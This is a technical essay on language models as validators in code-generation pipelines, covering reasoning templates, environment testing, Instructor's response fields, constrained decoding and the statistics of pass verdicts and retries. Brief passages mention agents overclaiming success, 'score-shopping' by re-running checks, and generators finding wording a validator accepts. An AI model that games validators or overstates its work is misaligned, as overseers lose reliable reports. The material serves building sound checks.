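A model can't find some errors by reading the artifacts alone. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) gives an example from Django, a large Python web framework. Two patches were meant to print the last two digits of a year. One called `format(year, "04d")` and kept the last two characters, and the other used a different formatting operator. A model reasoning freely decided that they were equivalent, which they would be if `format` were Python's built-in function. But the file in question defines its own `format`, which expects a date object, so the first patch crashes.

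Ugare and Chandra asked models to decide whether two patches would produce the same results on every test, which is a weaker requirement than full equivalence. The models had up to 100 steps and could use command-line tools to search and open files. They could run small scripts to check how Python behaves, but they couldn't run the repository's code or its tests.

The main idea is a template that the model has to fill in before it may answer. Ugare and Chandra call the result semi-formal reasoning. For each pair of patches, the model must:

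1. state which files each patch changes and how
2. state what behaviour the tests check
3. trace each test through the code under the first patch, and say whether it passes and why
4. do the same for the second patch and compare the outcomes
5. name a test that gives different results, if it thinks the patches differ
6. draw a conclusion from the definition of equivalence

To fill in the trace for the Django example, the model had to find out what `format` does, so it searched for the definition and found the local one.

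On 170 pairs that Ugare and Chandra had selected to be difficult, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, was right 78% of the time with free-form reasoning and 89% with the template, which took nearly three times as many steps. Most of the improvement was on equivalent pairs. The share of these that the model wrongly called different fell from 22% to 7%, while the share of differing pairs that it wrongly called equivalent only fell from 21% to 17%. The percentages imply 70 differing pairs, so the template prevented about three false approvals, which could easily be chance.

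A second experiment compared this method with single calls on 200 patches written by a coding agent, half of them correct. The model had to decide whether each patch matched a known correct one.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One call with the problem statement and both patches | 80% | 86% |
| One call, with the full text of the modified files added | 82% | 87.5% |
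| Exploring with free-form reasoning | 84.5% | 87% |
| Exploring with the template | 91.5% | 93% |

Repository access alone made no difference for Opus. Without the template, it evidently didn't open the right files or didn't follow up on what it found. Ugare and Chandra didn't report results for the template in a single call on this task, but they did for another task, locating bugs in Java programs. There the template helped both with and without exploration, and using the template with exploration did best.

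These figures are much better than those for GPT-4-turbo, but the task was easier because the model had a correct patch to compare with, which a generation pipeline lacks. A validator could still use the same template to compare a function with its description, tracing each claim in the description through the code, but these figures don't measure how accurate it would be at that.

The remaining errors were mostly failures to do what the template asked. Sometimes the model assumed what a function did without tracing it. When an outside library's source code wasn't available, it guessed from the function's name. In other cases it found a real difference but wrongly decided that the difference wouldn't change any test result.

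Ugare and Chandra call the completed template a certificate, but no program checks its claims the way Dafny would check a proof. A long, careful-looking argument can still be wrong. In a separate test on questions about code, the model traced five functions in detail but reported a problem that code further along already handled. The template also did not help every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained almost nothing from it on those questions and did slightly worse with it on a larger set of Java bugs.

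### Running the code and judging the result

Generated environments for AI agents, like the refund shop, are a natural case for running the code, because each tool is supposed to change stored data in a definite way. Song, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvScaler*, describe a system that generates such environments and tests each one with two models:

1. A testing model sees the list of tools and the current data, but not the code. It makes up one call, which may be deliberately invalid, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist.
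2. The environment runs the call.
3. A checking model receives the tool's source code, the call, the returned result, and the relevant data before and after.
4. The checking model answers Pass, Warning or Fail.

Pass means the tool did what it should. Warning means it worked but has a weakness, such as not checking its inputs. Fail means it changed the data incorrectly, left an error unhandled or broke a rule. With a Warning or a Fail, the checking model also gives a reason and suggests a solution.

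For the original refund function, the checking model would see a call with the amount 42 and see `refunded_cents` change from 0 to 42, which is more concrete than the code alone. If the source code included the description, which gives the amount in dollars, the mismatch would be hard to overlook.

But the "after" data comes from the code under inspection, so it will nearly always match that code, as would a test written from it. The checking model needs an independent idea of what the tool should do. Song and colleagues print an example environment that simulates a messaging app. According to its description, the tool `list_user_contacts` lists all the contacts associated with a user, but the code returns the contact records whose `contact_id` equals the user's own ID. That seems to search for the user's own entry rather than the people the user knows. Running the tool would return exactly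 the records the code selects, so a checking model that judged the output against the code would have no reason to report an error.

The loop repeats for 100 rounds, and the system discards any environment with an average below 0.85. It kept 191 of 266 environments. This threshold is loose enough that an environment could pass with two tools that fail every time. An environment has about 19 tools on average, so each gets roughly five calls if the testing model spreads them evenly, and two broken tools would account for about 11 of the 100 rounds. Broken tools may be tolerable in training data, but a real shop needs its refund tool to work.

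The most common failures were type errors and attribute errors, where the code uses the wrong kind of value or refers to a field that doesn't exist. Many of these crash the program, which an ordinary test script can detect without a model. Problems with keeping the data consistent came second, and the checking model is more likely to be worth its cost there. This testing made up about three quarters of the roughly $1 spent on each environment.

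Song and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 score the 191 surviving environments, partly on whether each tool's code matched its definition. The average scores were high, and the researchers found that the model's scores agreed closely with manual judgments. This is some evidence that most environments that pass the filter are decent, but it doesn't show how many of the 75 discarded ones were sound.

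### What other environment builders do after a failed check

Two other projects that generate test scenarios for agents rely less on a single score. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) builds scenarios that measure whether a model under pressure will choose a harmful tool over a safe one. It generates each scenario in five stages. After each stage, fixed tests check the structure and a model judges quality, coherence and realism. If either check fails, the system regenerates that stage.

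One of the fixed tests uses a program rather than a model to check whether an agent can complete the scenario by the safe route. The safe tool needs information that other tools reveal. Sehwag and colleagues represent these dependencies as a graph, which the program searches for a sequence of calls that provides all the required information. If there is none, the scenario fails. This works because they define each tool strictly by the information it takes in and gives out.

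*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also combines scripts with a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and returns feedback from both to the generator until the component passes. It then runs three different agents on the finished scenario. Here too the judgment follows a run, but people make it, by reviewing the recorded actions alongside the scenario's specification.

| | After a failed check | Human review before acceptance |
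|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | The system discards an environment whose average is too low. | None in the filter |
| Sehwag and colleagues | The system regenerates the stage that failed. | 54 reviewers answered questions about realism and coherence, and the researchers removed scenarios flagged as incoherent. |
| Naik and colleagues | The system regenerates the component, using the feedback. | At least two annotators examined each scenario, and both had to approve it. |

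None of the three lets the checking model put its own corrected version straight into the product. Naik and colleagues were especially cautious about repairs. When annotators rejected scenarios, the researchers used their comments to improve the generation prompts by hand, over three rounds.

The human review matters more in Naik and colleagues' pipeline because Claude Sonnet 4.5 both generates the scenarios and validates them. The model also grades the agents that later take the benchmark, and its grades agreed with those of human annotators on 56 of 60 cases. That agreement is evidence of how well it grades agents' actions, but it doesn't establish how well the model finds faults in scenarios it wrote.

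### When a second check rejects code that ran successfully

Some researchers add a model's judgment after the code has run. In *More with Less*, Shen, Xu and Zhang (2026) translated 30 small scientific programs among CUDA, OpenMP and SYCL, three ways to program graphics processors and other parallel hardware. Six translation directions and three open-source models make 540 translations for their system.

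The system both detects and repairs failures. A real compiler checks each translation, and fixed rules sort any errors by type. Most errors go to a step that patches the code, while memory faults go to a separate repair step. If the compiler's log is empty, the system translates the program again. Once the code compiles, the system runs it. If the program exits normally and its output contains no failure marker, the system records the translation as equivalent and stops.

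That is a weak test of equivalence. If the original program checks its own result and prints "FAIL" when the result is wrong, the translation must reproduce that check, or it will never print "FAIL". Shen and colleagues list stricter requirements for scientific code: the numbers must match within a small tolerance, the work must run on the graphics processor without silently falling back to the main one, and repeated runs must give the same result. A program could violate the second requirement and still print correct output.

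They therefore had a model inspect the translations afterwards, outside the repair loop. They describe the faults it found as false positives of the earlier check, meaning that the check had wrongly approved those translations. This is accurate only if the model was right, and a model can wrongly reject a translation that runs successfully. Suppose 1,000 translations run successfully and 50 of them are faulty. A second check that catches all 50 but wrongly fails 10% of the sound ones would reject 145 translations, and 95 of those rejections would be mistakes. The number of rejections would be the same if all 145 translations were faulty, so the count alone can't show how many rejections were correct.

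Independent tests must confirm the model's rejections, and all of the stricter requirements can be measured. A researcher can run the original and the translation on new inputs and compare the numbers, use a profiler to see which processor did the work, and repeat the run to look for changes. The model's stated reason can help the researcher choose a test. For example, if the stated reason is that a translation skips the last few elements of an array, the researcher can run it on an array whose size would expose that error.

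## The response format: a boolean, a reason and revised content

The model must return its judgment in a form that a program can read and act on. The refund prompt asked for three fields: a verdict, a reason and a revised function. Ordinary code then decides what to do with each combination of values, and a careless rule can let a flawed function through even when the model correctly judged it to be flawed.

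### Instructor's three fields

Instructor publishes the source code of its validator, which makes it easy to follow exactly what happens to a reply. Instructor's *Validation* recommends the validator for consistency checks, among other uses. A developer writes a rule in plain English, and the library asks a model whether a value follows it. The current version of Instructor's *API Reference* gives the reply three fields:

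| Field | Content | If the model leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `is_valid` | True or false | Instructor rejects the reply and asks the model again |
| `reason` | An error message, if the value is invalid | The field is empty |
| `fixed_value` | A suggested replacement, if the value is invalid | The field is empty |

A separate option, `allow_override`, lets the replacement take effect. It is off by default. In outline, the code does this:

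```
if is_valid is true:
    keep the original value
else if allow_override is on and fixed_value isn't empty (null):
    use fixed_value
else:
    raise an error that contains the reason
```

In an older version of Instructor's *API Reference*, the code raised the error before it checked `fixed_value`, so developers who turned on the override still got an error. Instructor has since swapped the two steps. Its self-critique example still turns on the override and describes an error message as the expected result, but with the current code the reader may get a rewritten answer and no error.

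The older version also gave `is_valid` a default of true, which was a more serious problem. Suppose a model checked the refund components and replied only:

```json
{"reason": "The function takes cents, but the description assumes dollars."}
```

The model found the fault but left out the verdict, which defaulted to true, so the components passed. An empty reply would also have passed. A default of false would be safer, but it would count every malformed reply as a rejection and inflate the false rejection rate. The current version has no default, which is best because a missing verdict is then treated as an error in the call, not a judgment about the code.

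The current code still has some gaps. If the model fails a value and copies the same value into `fixed_value`, the override returns it without an error, so a fail verdict has the effect of a pass. An empty string also counts as a replacement, because the code only checks that the field isn't null. In both cases the library follows its rules, and a developer who reads only the final value won't know anything went wrong.

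Instructor can also accept values that the model failed if someone starts Python with the `-O` option. It raises its error with an `assert` statement, which Python skips under `-O`, so the code returns the original value unless the override replaced it. Few people use `-O`, but raising an ordinary error instead of using `assert` would avoid the problem.

When a replacement overrides the original value, Pydantic, the data-checking library that Instructor uses, still confirms that the new value has the right type, but nothing checks its meaning, and any text is a valid string. Guardrails AI, another library for checking model output, has a more careful option that fixes the output with ordinary code, validates the fixed version, and asks the model to try again if validation fails. The same steps would work for a fix written by a model, though the second check could repeat the first one's mistakes.

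### What the reason is for

With the override off, the reason explains the verdict to a developer and also becomes part of the generating model's next prompt. Instructor's *Validation and Reasking* describes how the library adds the error message to the conversation and prompts the model to correct its output. A reason such as "The test assumes dollars but the function takes cents" identifies what to fix. If the reason is empty, the prompt amounts to an instruction to try something different.

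A reason can also reveal that the validator is applying a rule nobody wrote. Instructor's guide to semantic validation prints a run in which GPT-4.1 mini, a 2025 model, describes a washing machine. The validator rejected all three attempts. In its last reason, it said the text lacked technical information, which none of the guide's five rules required. It had rejected the second attempt partly for the phrase "reliable performance", although the guide also prints a successful result that includes "reliable and efficient cleaning". One example can't establish an error rate, but without the reasons a developer would have seen only three failures.

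The same guide has an example closer to the refund case. It checks whether a report's summary matches its key findings, using the three standard fields. If the verdict is false, the program raises an error with the reason and ignores `fixed_value`. That is sensible, because the report has a title, a summary and a list of findings, and `fixed_value` doesn't indicate which of them it replaces. The refund prompt avoids this ambiguity by naming its field `revised_code` and asking for a function. But if the description is what should change, the validator has nowhere to put a corrected one.

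### Other ways to return a judgment

Some pipelines omit the verdict. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) turns car crash reports into scenarios for a driving simulator. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, drafts each scenario from a sketch of the crash, a written summary and the relevant traffic rules. The model then checks the draft against the same material and returns only the revised scenario.

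This format avoids a contradiction between verdict and revision, but it loses information. A program can compare the draft with the revision to see what changed, but it can't tell a correction from a rewording. An unchanged draft may be sound, or the model may have missed a fault. The model also has nowhere to report that the sketch and the summary disagree, although the prompt requires the road layout to match both. Safa and colleagues report that the extracted details were 100% correct for environment and road, 97% for traffic-rule violations and 98% for vehicle movements. Those figures describe the finished scenarios, so they don't show how many faults the check removed or introduced.

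The opposite design returns a verdict and no revision. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, generate user requests to go with function calls. A filter throws out requests that are unrealistic or don't match the call. A model then uses the filter's results to improve the generator's prompt for the next round, without revising the rejected requests. Discarding a short request wastes little work, but discarding a large environment because of a single wrong unit is less attractive.

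A verdict can have more than two values. Song and colleagues' environment-testing system used Pass, Warning and Fail. FFAI, a small Python library that uses a second model as a judge, uses true for a pass, false for a fail and None if the validation itself didn't work. None distinguishes a broken check from wrong code, but the program has to handle it explicitly. A program that accepts a result only if it is true will treat None as a failure, while one that rejects a result only if it is false will let None through.

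A check can also return a score instead of a boolean. In *As Expected?*, Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026) have an AI agent plan several actions at once and predict the result of each. After each action, a program compares the prediction with the actual result. For text, it converts both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, measures how similar the lists are, and continues only if the score is above 0.6. A developer can change that threshold later, which isn't possible with a boolean.

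Zhu and colleagues found that this simple comparison worked almost as well as asking a language model on 300 hand-labelled pairs from a text-based science game, but the game's messages are short and predictable. Two refund descriptions that differ only in the words "cents" and "dollars" would probably get a high similarity score, so it is a poor fit for the refund check.

#### Polarity and duplicate fields

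Whether "yes" means pass or fail depends on the question. AdaPlanner, a system that Zhu and colleagues adapted for comparison with their own, writes an agent's plan as Python code and makes a separate model call to check the syntax. Such a check might ask "Does this code contain errors?", where "yes" means fail. If the next check in the pipeline asks "Do these components agree?", "yes" means pass. A program that treats every "yes" as a pass will approve only the plans with syntax errors. Named values such as `"pass"` and `"fail"` prevent this mistake, as does a descriptive field name such as `has_errors`.

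Duplicate fields cause a related problem. Suppose a validator returns a report with an overall status and a separate field for a test run:

```json
{
  "status": "VALIDATED",
  "runtime_check": false
}
```

If the pipeline reads only the status, the refund function passes even though its test failed. Asking the model to be more careful might make this rarer, but not asking it for the status is simpler. The test runner reports whether the test passed, and a line of code can compute the overall status from that result and the model's verdict.

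### When the verdict and the revised code disagree

Under the refund prompt, a model should return a revised function if the components disagree and null if they agree. It can break that rule by returning null when they disagree or a function when they agree. The table lists every combination and what Instructor's current logic would do in each case if `allow_override` were on and `fixed_value` held the revised function.

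| Verdict | Revised function | Instructor's logic | What the refund pipeline should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | None | Keeps the original | Accept the original. |
| Pass | Same as the original | Keeps the original | Accept the original. The copy is harmless. |
| Pass | Changed | Keeps the original and drops the revision | Treat the result as unresolved. Run the test on both versions and validate again. |
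| Fail | None | Raises an error | Regenerate, using the reason, or ask a person. |
| Fail | Same as the original | Returns the original with no error | Treat it as a failure without a fix. The description or test may be the faulty component. |
| Fail | Changed | Returns the revision unchecked | Treat the revision as a new candidate, then test and validate it. |
| Missing or unreadable | Anything | Asks the model again, then raises an error | Repeat the call. Never count it as a pass. |

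A passing verdict with changed code needs the most care because both simple rules are risky. Always keeping the original may discard a real correction that the model made only while rewriting the function, while always taking the revision may replace a sound function with one that multiplies by 100. Cosmetic changes aren't worth adopting either, since the validator's instructions exclude style.

Checking whether a revision fixed anything requires running the test, not just comparing the text. The original refund function has the comment `# amount is in cents`. A model could change "cents" to "dollars" and leave the calculation alone. The revised function would look consistent with the description but would still treat the amount as cents, so it would fail the test.

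A good revision can also break code that wasn't in the prompt. If another part of the shop already passes cents to the refund function, the corrected version, which takes dollars, refunds 100 times too much. The pipeline therefore has to rerun any checks on code that uses the function, not just the checks that failed.

A stricter schema can rule out some contradictory replies by allowing only two kinds: a pass without a revised function, or a fail with one. But it doesn't fix the cause of the contradictions. A model that would have returned "pass" with a changed function now has to change the verdict or omit the function, and the pipeline loses a sign that something is wrong. While developers are still testing a validator, it is more useful to allow contradictions and count them. Separately, asking for a fix can also change the verdict.

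### How constrained decoding works

A developer can ask for a format in the prompt, but the model may not comply. Constrained decoding enforces the format while the model writes. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. With constrained decoding, the process is:

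1. The software converts the required format into rules about what may come next.
2. The model assigns its probabilities as usual.
3. The software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero.
4. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1, and picks a token.
5. It updates the rules for the new position and repeats.

If A is the set of allowed tokens and p(t) is the model's probability for token t, the new probability of an allowed token is:

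p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(s), where the sum runs over every s in A

Suppose the model has written `"is_consistent":` and the schema requires a boolean next. The model gives `true` a probability of 0.3 and `false` 0.2. The other 0.5 is spread over tokens that would begin a different kind of answer, such as a remark that the unit is unclear. The software that enforces the schema removes those tokens, which raises `true` to 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 and `false` to 0.4. The reply is now sure to contain a boolean, even though half of the model's probability was on other answers. The software enforces only the format, so it can't steer the model toward the right boolean.

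A boolean verdict cannot represent cases where nothing settles which component is right, or where the code needed for a judgment is missing. Adding `"unclear"` as a permitted verdict lets the model report these cases. Someone then has to decide what happens to them, and a model could overuse the option to avoid difficult judgments.

Guarantees also differ between products. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes JSON mode, which ensures that a reply is valid JSON, from a newer OpenAI feature that enforces a particular schema. A valid reply in JSON mode can still lack `is_consistent`. The schema feature guarantees a field only if the schema requires it, and Instructor's code for generating schemas lists a field as required only if it has no default. The old default for `is_valid` therefore had another disadvantage, because the schema would have allowed the model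 to omit the verdict.

### Does a fixed format lower accuracy?

Tam and colleagues compared free text with several levels of format restriction on reasoning and classification tasks. They used nine prompts, which varied the wording of the task and of the format. The GPT-4o mini results are the most useful for current practice because they include the enforced schema. The figures are average accuracy in percent.

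| Task | Free text | Format requested in the prompt | JSON mode | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 94.6 | 87.2 | 87.0 | 91.7 |
| Tracking objects as people swap them | 82.9 | 81.5 | 76.4 | 81.8 |
| Joining the last letters of several words | 83.1 | 84.7 | 76.0 | 86.1 |

JSON mode scored lowest on all three tasks, even though the enforced schema was stricter. The enforced schema scored higher than free text on the last task, so the results don't support a general rule that more restriction lowers accuracy. The differences between free text and the enforced schema are also small compared with the effect of rewording the prompt, which typically moved the scores by several points.

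On GSM8K, Tam and colleagues compared a prompt that only asked for JSON with one that also specified the fields. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored about 89% with both, but specifying the fields lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 75% to 49% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 87% to 23%.

Tam and colleagues conclude that unreadable replies were not the main reason for such drops. This is convincing for GPT-3.5 Turbo, since only 0.13% of its JSON replies on GSM8K failed to parse, but less so for Claude 3 Haiku, where 60% failed. Much of Haiku's apparent loss probably came from broken JSON rather than worse arithmetic. Tam and colleagues also found that a second call to repair the format raised the scores in JSON and YAML, another structured text format. A validation pipeline can detect unreadable JSON and repeat the call, but a wrong verdict in valid JSON passes undetected.

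Format restrictions sometimes helped with classification. Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, possibly because the format stopped it from giving answers outside the list. A pass/fail verdict is also a choice from a short list, but reaching it may require tracing a value through several functions. The format could therefore make a consistency check less accurate, as it did with the maths problems, or more accurate, as it did with the diagnoses. The models in these experiments are small by current standards and date from 2024 or earlier, so it is uncertain how much the format would affect a validator built today.

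If a format causes problems, a pipeline can separate the judgment from the formatting. Tam and colleagues had models answer in ordinary language, then convert the answer to the required format in a second step. Most models scored almost the same as with free text, though Llama 3 8B lost a little accuracy through conversion errors. This approach suits a verdict and a short reason better than revised code, because the second step would have to copy a whole function without changing a character. A program can copy the code instead and leave only the verdict and the reason to the model.

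### Reasoning before the verdict

A model writes its reply in order, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a reason can affect the verdict only if it comes first. Otherwise it can only justify a verdict already given. Tam and colleagues found this problem behind one of the poor results for JSON mode. On the last-letters task, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every JSON-mode reply, so the comparison with other formats was partly a comparison of field order.

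It also shows that a model may not follow the requested field order. JSON treats the fields of an object as unordered, so an ordinary parser will accept a reply that puts the answer first. A pipeline that depends on the order needs a decoder that enforces it, or at least a check on the raw text.

Instructor's validator and the refund prompt both list `is_valid` first. Many current models reason privately before they write the visible reply, which should make the order of the visible fields less important. But developers can turn that reasoning off to save time and money, and Instructor's semantic validation guide includes a configuration that does so by setting the reasoning effort to "none". If the model then writes the fields in the order listed, it writes its verdict before any analysis.

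Moving the existing `reason` field to the front wouldn't fully solve this. Instructor defines the field as an error message that stays empty when the value is valid. A model that has to fill it in first must decide at once whether to write an error or leave it empty, and that decision is already the verdict. The first field should be one that the model fills in either way. For the refund components, it could record what each one assumes:

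```json
{
  "function_unit": "cents",
  "description_unit": "dollars",
  "test_unit": "dollars",
  "reason": "The function adds amount to a total in cents. The others use dollars.",
  "is_consistent": false
}
```

The first three fields make the model examine each component separately. They also let a program check the verdict, because `is_consistent` should never be true when the units differ. For this one question, the program could work out the verdict itself, and the last field could be dropped. But designing such fields requires knowing in advance that units matter, so a validator that has to detect any kind of disagreement still needs a general analysis field.

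Putting the analysis before the verdict may help only modestly when judging code. Tam and colleagues measured the effect on puzzles where step-by-step reasoning clearly helps, but Crupi and colleagues found that such reasoning made little difference when GPT-4-turbo judged functions. Putting the analysis first still adds almost no overhead if the pipeline already asks for a reason. A rationale can also contradict the verdict that follows it, so reading the analysis doesn't replace measuring the error rates.

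### Code inside JSON

Revised code is harder to put in a JSON field than a verdict or a sentence. JSON stores text between double quotes, so the model must write each line break in the code as `\n`, put a backslash before every double quote, and double every backslash. The corrected refund function is easy because it is two lines long and uses single quotes, but longer functions give the model many more chances to make an escaping mistake.

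Some escaping mistakes break the code but leave the JSON valid. Suppose a revised Python function uses the search pattern `\bUSD\b`, where `\b` marks the edge of a word. Inside JSON, the model must write this as `\\bUSD\\b`. If it writes single backslashes, the JSON is still valid, but the parser turns each `\b` into a backspace character. The function then runs without an error and never finds "USD". Constrained decoding can't prevent this because the reply has the right form. Storing the code as a list of lines removes the need to write line breaks as `\n`, but quotes and backslashes must still be escaped.

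The experiments by Tam and colleagues are little help in judging how much this matters in practice, because the replies contained only some reasoning and a short final answer. They show, however, that no structured format is best for every model. On the diagnosis task, 87% of Claude 3 Haiku's YAML replies were unreadable, but almost none of its JSON replies were. On the last-letters task, 18% of Llama 3 8B's XML replies were unreadable, compared with 0.15% of its JSON replies. A team that wants code in a structured reply should test the format with its own model and with functions as long as the ones it will use.

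A complete revised file uses far more of a model call's output limit than a verdict does, so the reply is more likely to be cut off. Constrained decoding makes the reply follow JSON syntax, but it can't finish the reply once the limit is reached. Instructor raises an error when the provider reports that a reply stopped at the limit. In a pipeline without such a check, the truncation will usually still cause a parsing error, because JSON that stops in the middle of a string is invalid.

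Instructor can deliver partial results while the model is still writing, which is useful for showing progress on a screen. In that mode it deliberately accepts incomplete JSON, so `revised_code` may contain only the first half of a function. If the text stops between two lines, that half may still be valid Python. A pipeline should therefore wait for the finished reply before it runs or saves any code.

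A model can also shorten the code itself without reaching the length limit, for example by writing only the changed lines and a comment such as `# rest of the function unchanged`. The JSON is still complete and contains every required field. If the pipeline replaces the old function with this text, it deletes the code that the comment stands for. A test suite will catch the loss only if it covers the missing lines. Comparing the old and new versions can catch it without tests, because correcting one wrong unit shouldn't delete forty lines.

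The simplest way to avoid the escaping problems is to keep the code out of the JSON. The model can return the analysis and verdict as a small JSON object, followed by the revised function in an ordinary code block, where it needs no escaping. The pipeline can also make two calls, requesting a revised function only after a fail verdict. Two calls cost more when many components fail, but they keep long code out of the verdict response and prevent unrequested rewrites of components that pass.

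## What a pass verdict is worth and how to measure a validator

A pass doesn't guarantee that an artifact is sound. How much confidence it justifies depends on the validator's two error rates and on how much of the pipeline's output was sound to begin with. Let:

- p be the share of artifacts that are sound before the check
- a be the share of sound artifacts that the validator passes (1 minus the false rejection rate)
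- b be the share of flawed artifacts that it passes (the false approval rate)

Of all artifacts, a share pa is sound and passes, and a share (1 − p)b is flawed and passes. The probability that a passed artifact is sound is therefore:

P(sound, given a pass) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose a validator passes 80% of sound artifacts (a = 0.8) and 30% of flawed ones (b = 0.3), and it checks 100 artifacts. If 70 are sound, it passes 56 of them and 9 of the 30 flawed ones, so 86% of the passed artifacts are sound. If only 30 are sound, it passes 24 of them and 21 of the 70 flawed ones, so only 53% of the passed artifacts are sound. A pass from the same validator is therefore much less reliable when the generator produces mostly flawed artifacts.

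A pass multiplies the odds that an artifact is sound by a/b, which is about 2.7 here. Reducing false approvals therefore tends to help more than reducing false rejections. When 30% of artifacts are sound, halving the false approval rate b raises the share of passed artifacts that are sound from 53% to 70%, while eliminating false rejections raises it only to 59%.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports counts for a verifier that checked 229 finished attempts by AI agents at retail tasks, of which 92 (40%) were correct. The verifier rejected 83 of the 137 incorrect attempts and 16 of the correct ones, so 76 of the 130 it passed (58%) were correct. Its rejections were more reliable, since 84% of the attempts it rejected were incorrect. On a smaller set of airline tasks, 29% of all attempts were correct, compared with 38% of those it passed.

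### Checking the same artifact again

Some pipelines resubmit a failed artifact in case the validator was wrong. If the example validator errs independently each time, a flawed artifact fails five checks in a row with probability 0.7⁵, or 0.17, so it passes at least once with probability 0.83. But if the validator always makes the same error on the same item, a flawed artifact that fails once will fail every time, and the false approval rate stays at 30%.

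Repeating a check can also make a validator stricter, depending on how the pipeline combines the verdicts. The table assumes that errors are independent across checks. If every check makes the same errors, every row is the same as the first.

| Rule for accepting an artifact | Flawed artifacts accepted | Sound artifacts accepted | Accepted artifacts that are sound (p = 0.7) | Accepted artifacts that are sound (p = 0.3) |
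|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 30% | 80% | 86% | 53% |
| Any pass in five checks | 83% | almost 100% | 74% | 34% |
| At least three passes in five | 16% | 94% | 93% | 71% |
| Five passes in five | 0.2% | 33% | almost 100% | 98% |

Accepting any pass in five makes the verdict nearly worthless: 74% of the accepted artifacts are sound, when 70% were sound without any check.

Evidence from repeated calls fits the assumption that errors repeat better than the assumption that they are independent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 agent runs eight times each from identical input, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91% of cases. If a validator passed every flawed artifact with an independent probability of 0.3 on each call, all eight verdicts on an artifact would agree only 6% of the time.

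Other judges have been less stable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each of 50 comparisons between two answers, with the randomness setting at zero. The model gave the same verdict all ten times on 80% of them. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) ran a security pipeline ten times on each of 26 coding prompts with each of four Claude models. On average, 81% of the runs for a prompt gave its most common verdict, though some of the variation may have come from differences in the generated code.

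Most validators therefore fall between the two assumptions. Suppose that a fifth of flawed artifacts always pass and the rest pass 12.5% of the time, independently on each check. A single check passes 30% of flawed artifacts, as before, but a pipeline that accepts an artifact if it passes any of five checks will accept 59% of them. The false approval rate for single checks isn't enough to predict this, so developers whose pipelines retry should measure the error rates of the whole retry procedure.

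Majority voting has the same limitation. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) used verdicts from eight LLM judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On MATH-500, replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine such calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 51% to 53% and of correct answers from 93% to 96%, which made almost no difference to the final success rate. On GPQA, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the final success rate by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the number of candidate answers.

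According to Iyengar, extra votes make an accepted answer less reliable exactly when they increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. Voting reinforces the verdict that most calls already favour, even when those calls share a mistake.

There is good reason to repeat a check that malfunctioned, because its verdict is not evidence about the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives examples such as a test run that timed out on an overloaded machine and a judge that received only part of a code change. It uses the term "score-shopping" for repeating a check that worked in the hope of a better answer. Recording the artifact, validator version and environment for each check makes it possible to distinguish justified repeats from score-shopping.

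### Generating a new candidate after each failure

A pipeline can also discard the failed artifact and generate another. More attempts make it more likely that some candidate passes, but they don't make a pass more reliable if every candidate has the same chance of being sound and the validator's error rates don't change. Under those conditions, the first accepted candidate is sound with the probability given by the original formula. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the equivalent result for the probability that the accepted candidate is wrong, which is the rate of wrong acceptances divided by the rate of all acceptances.

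Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed this limit for generated code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They collected many solutions per task from models of different strengths on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. They used each problem's original tests as the verifier, then used much larger test suites to check which of the passing solutions were correct.

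Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to fail the larger test suites. For some models, even the passing solutions were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o. No number of attempts could close that gap, because the tests would still accept wrong solutions.

In practice, passes become less reliable with each attempt, because tasks differ in difficulty. The pipeline solves the easy tasks quickly, so the later attempts are mostly on hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues model this with figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy and the generator solves them 87% of the time. It solves the remaining, hard tasks 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct solution and 25% of wrong ones. Putting these figures into their equations gives:

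| Attempt on which a solution first passes | Chance that it is correct |
|---|---|
| First | 84% |
| Second | 58% |
| Third | 42% |

If the harm from accepting a wrong solution equals the benefit from accepting a correct one, the third attempt does more harm than good on average, even if computing is free. In experiments with real solutions, Stroebl and colleagues found that when the harm was four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, and when the harm was large enough, the best number was zero.

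*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) supports this with human checks of maths answers. The more attempts a question needed before an answer passed, the more often human experts found the passing answer wrong. LLM judges that assessed the same answers underestimated the problem.

A generator that learns from the validator's feedback is harder to analyse because the candidates and the error rates both change. The reason given for a failure might help the generator fix a real fault or find wording that the validator accepts. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, warn that a verifier that is reliable on isolated queries can accumulate false acceptances in such a loop.

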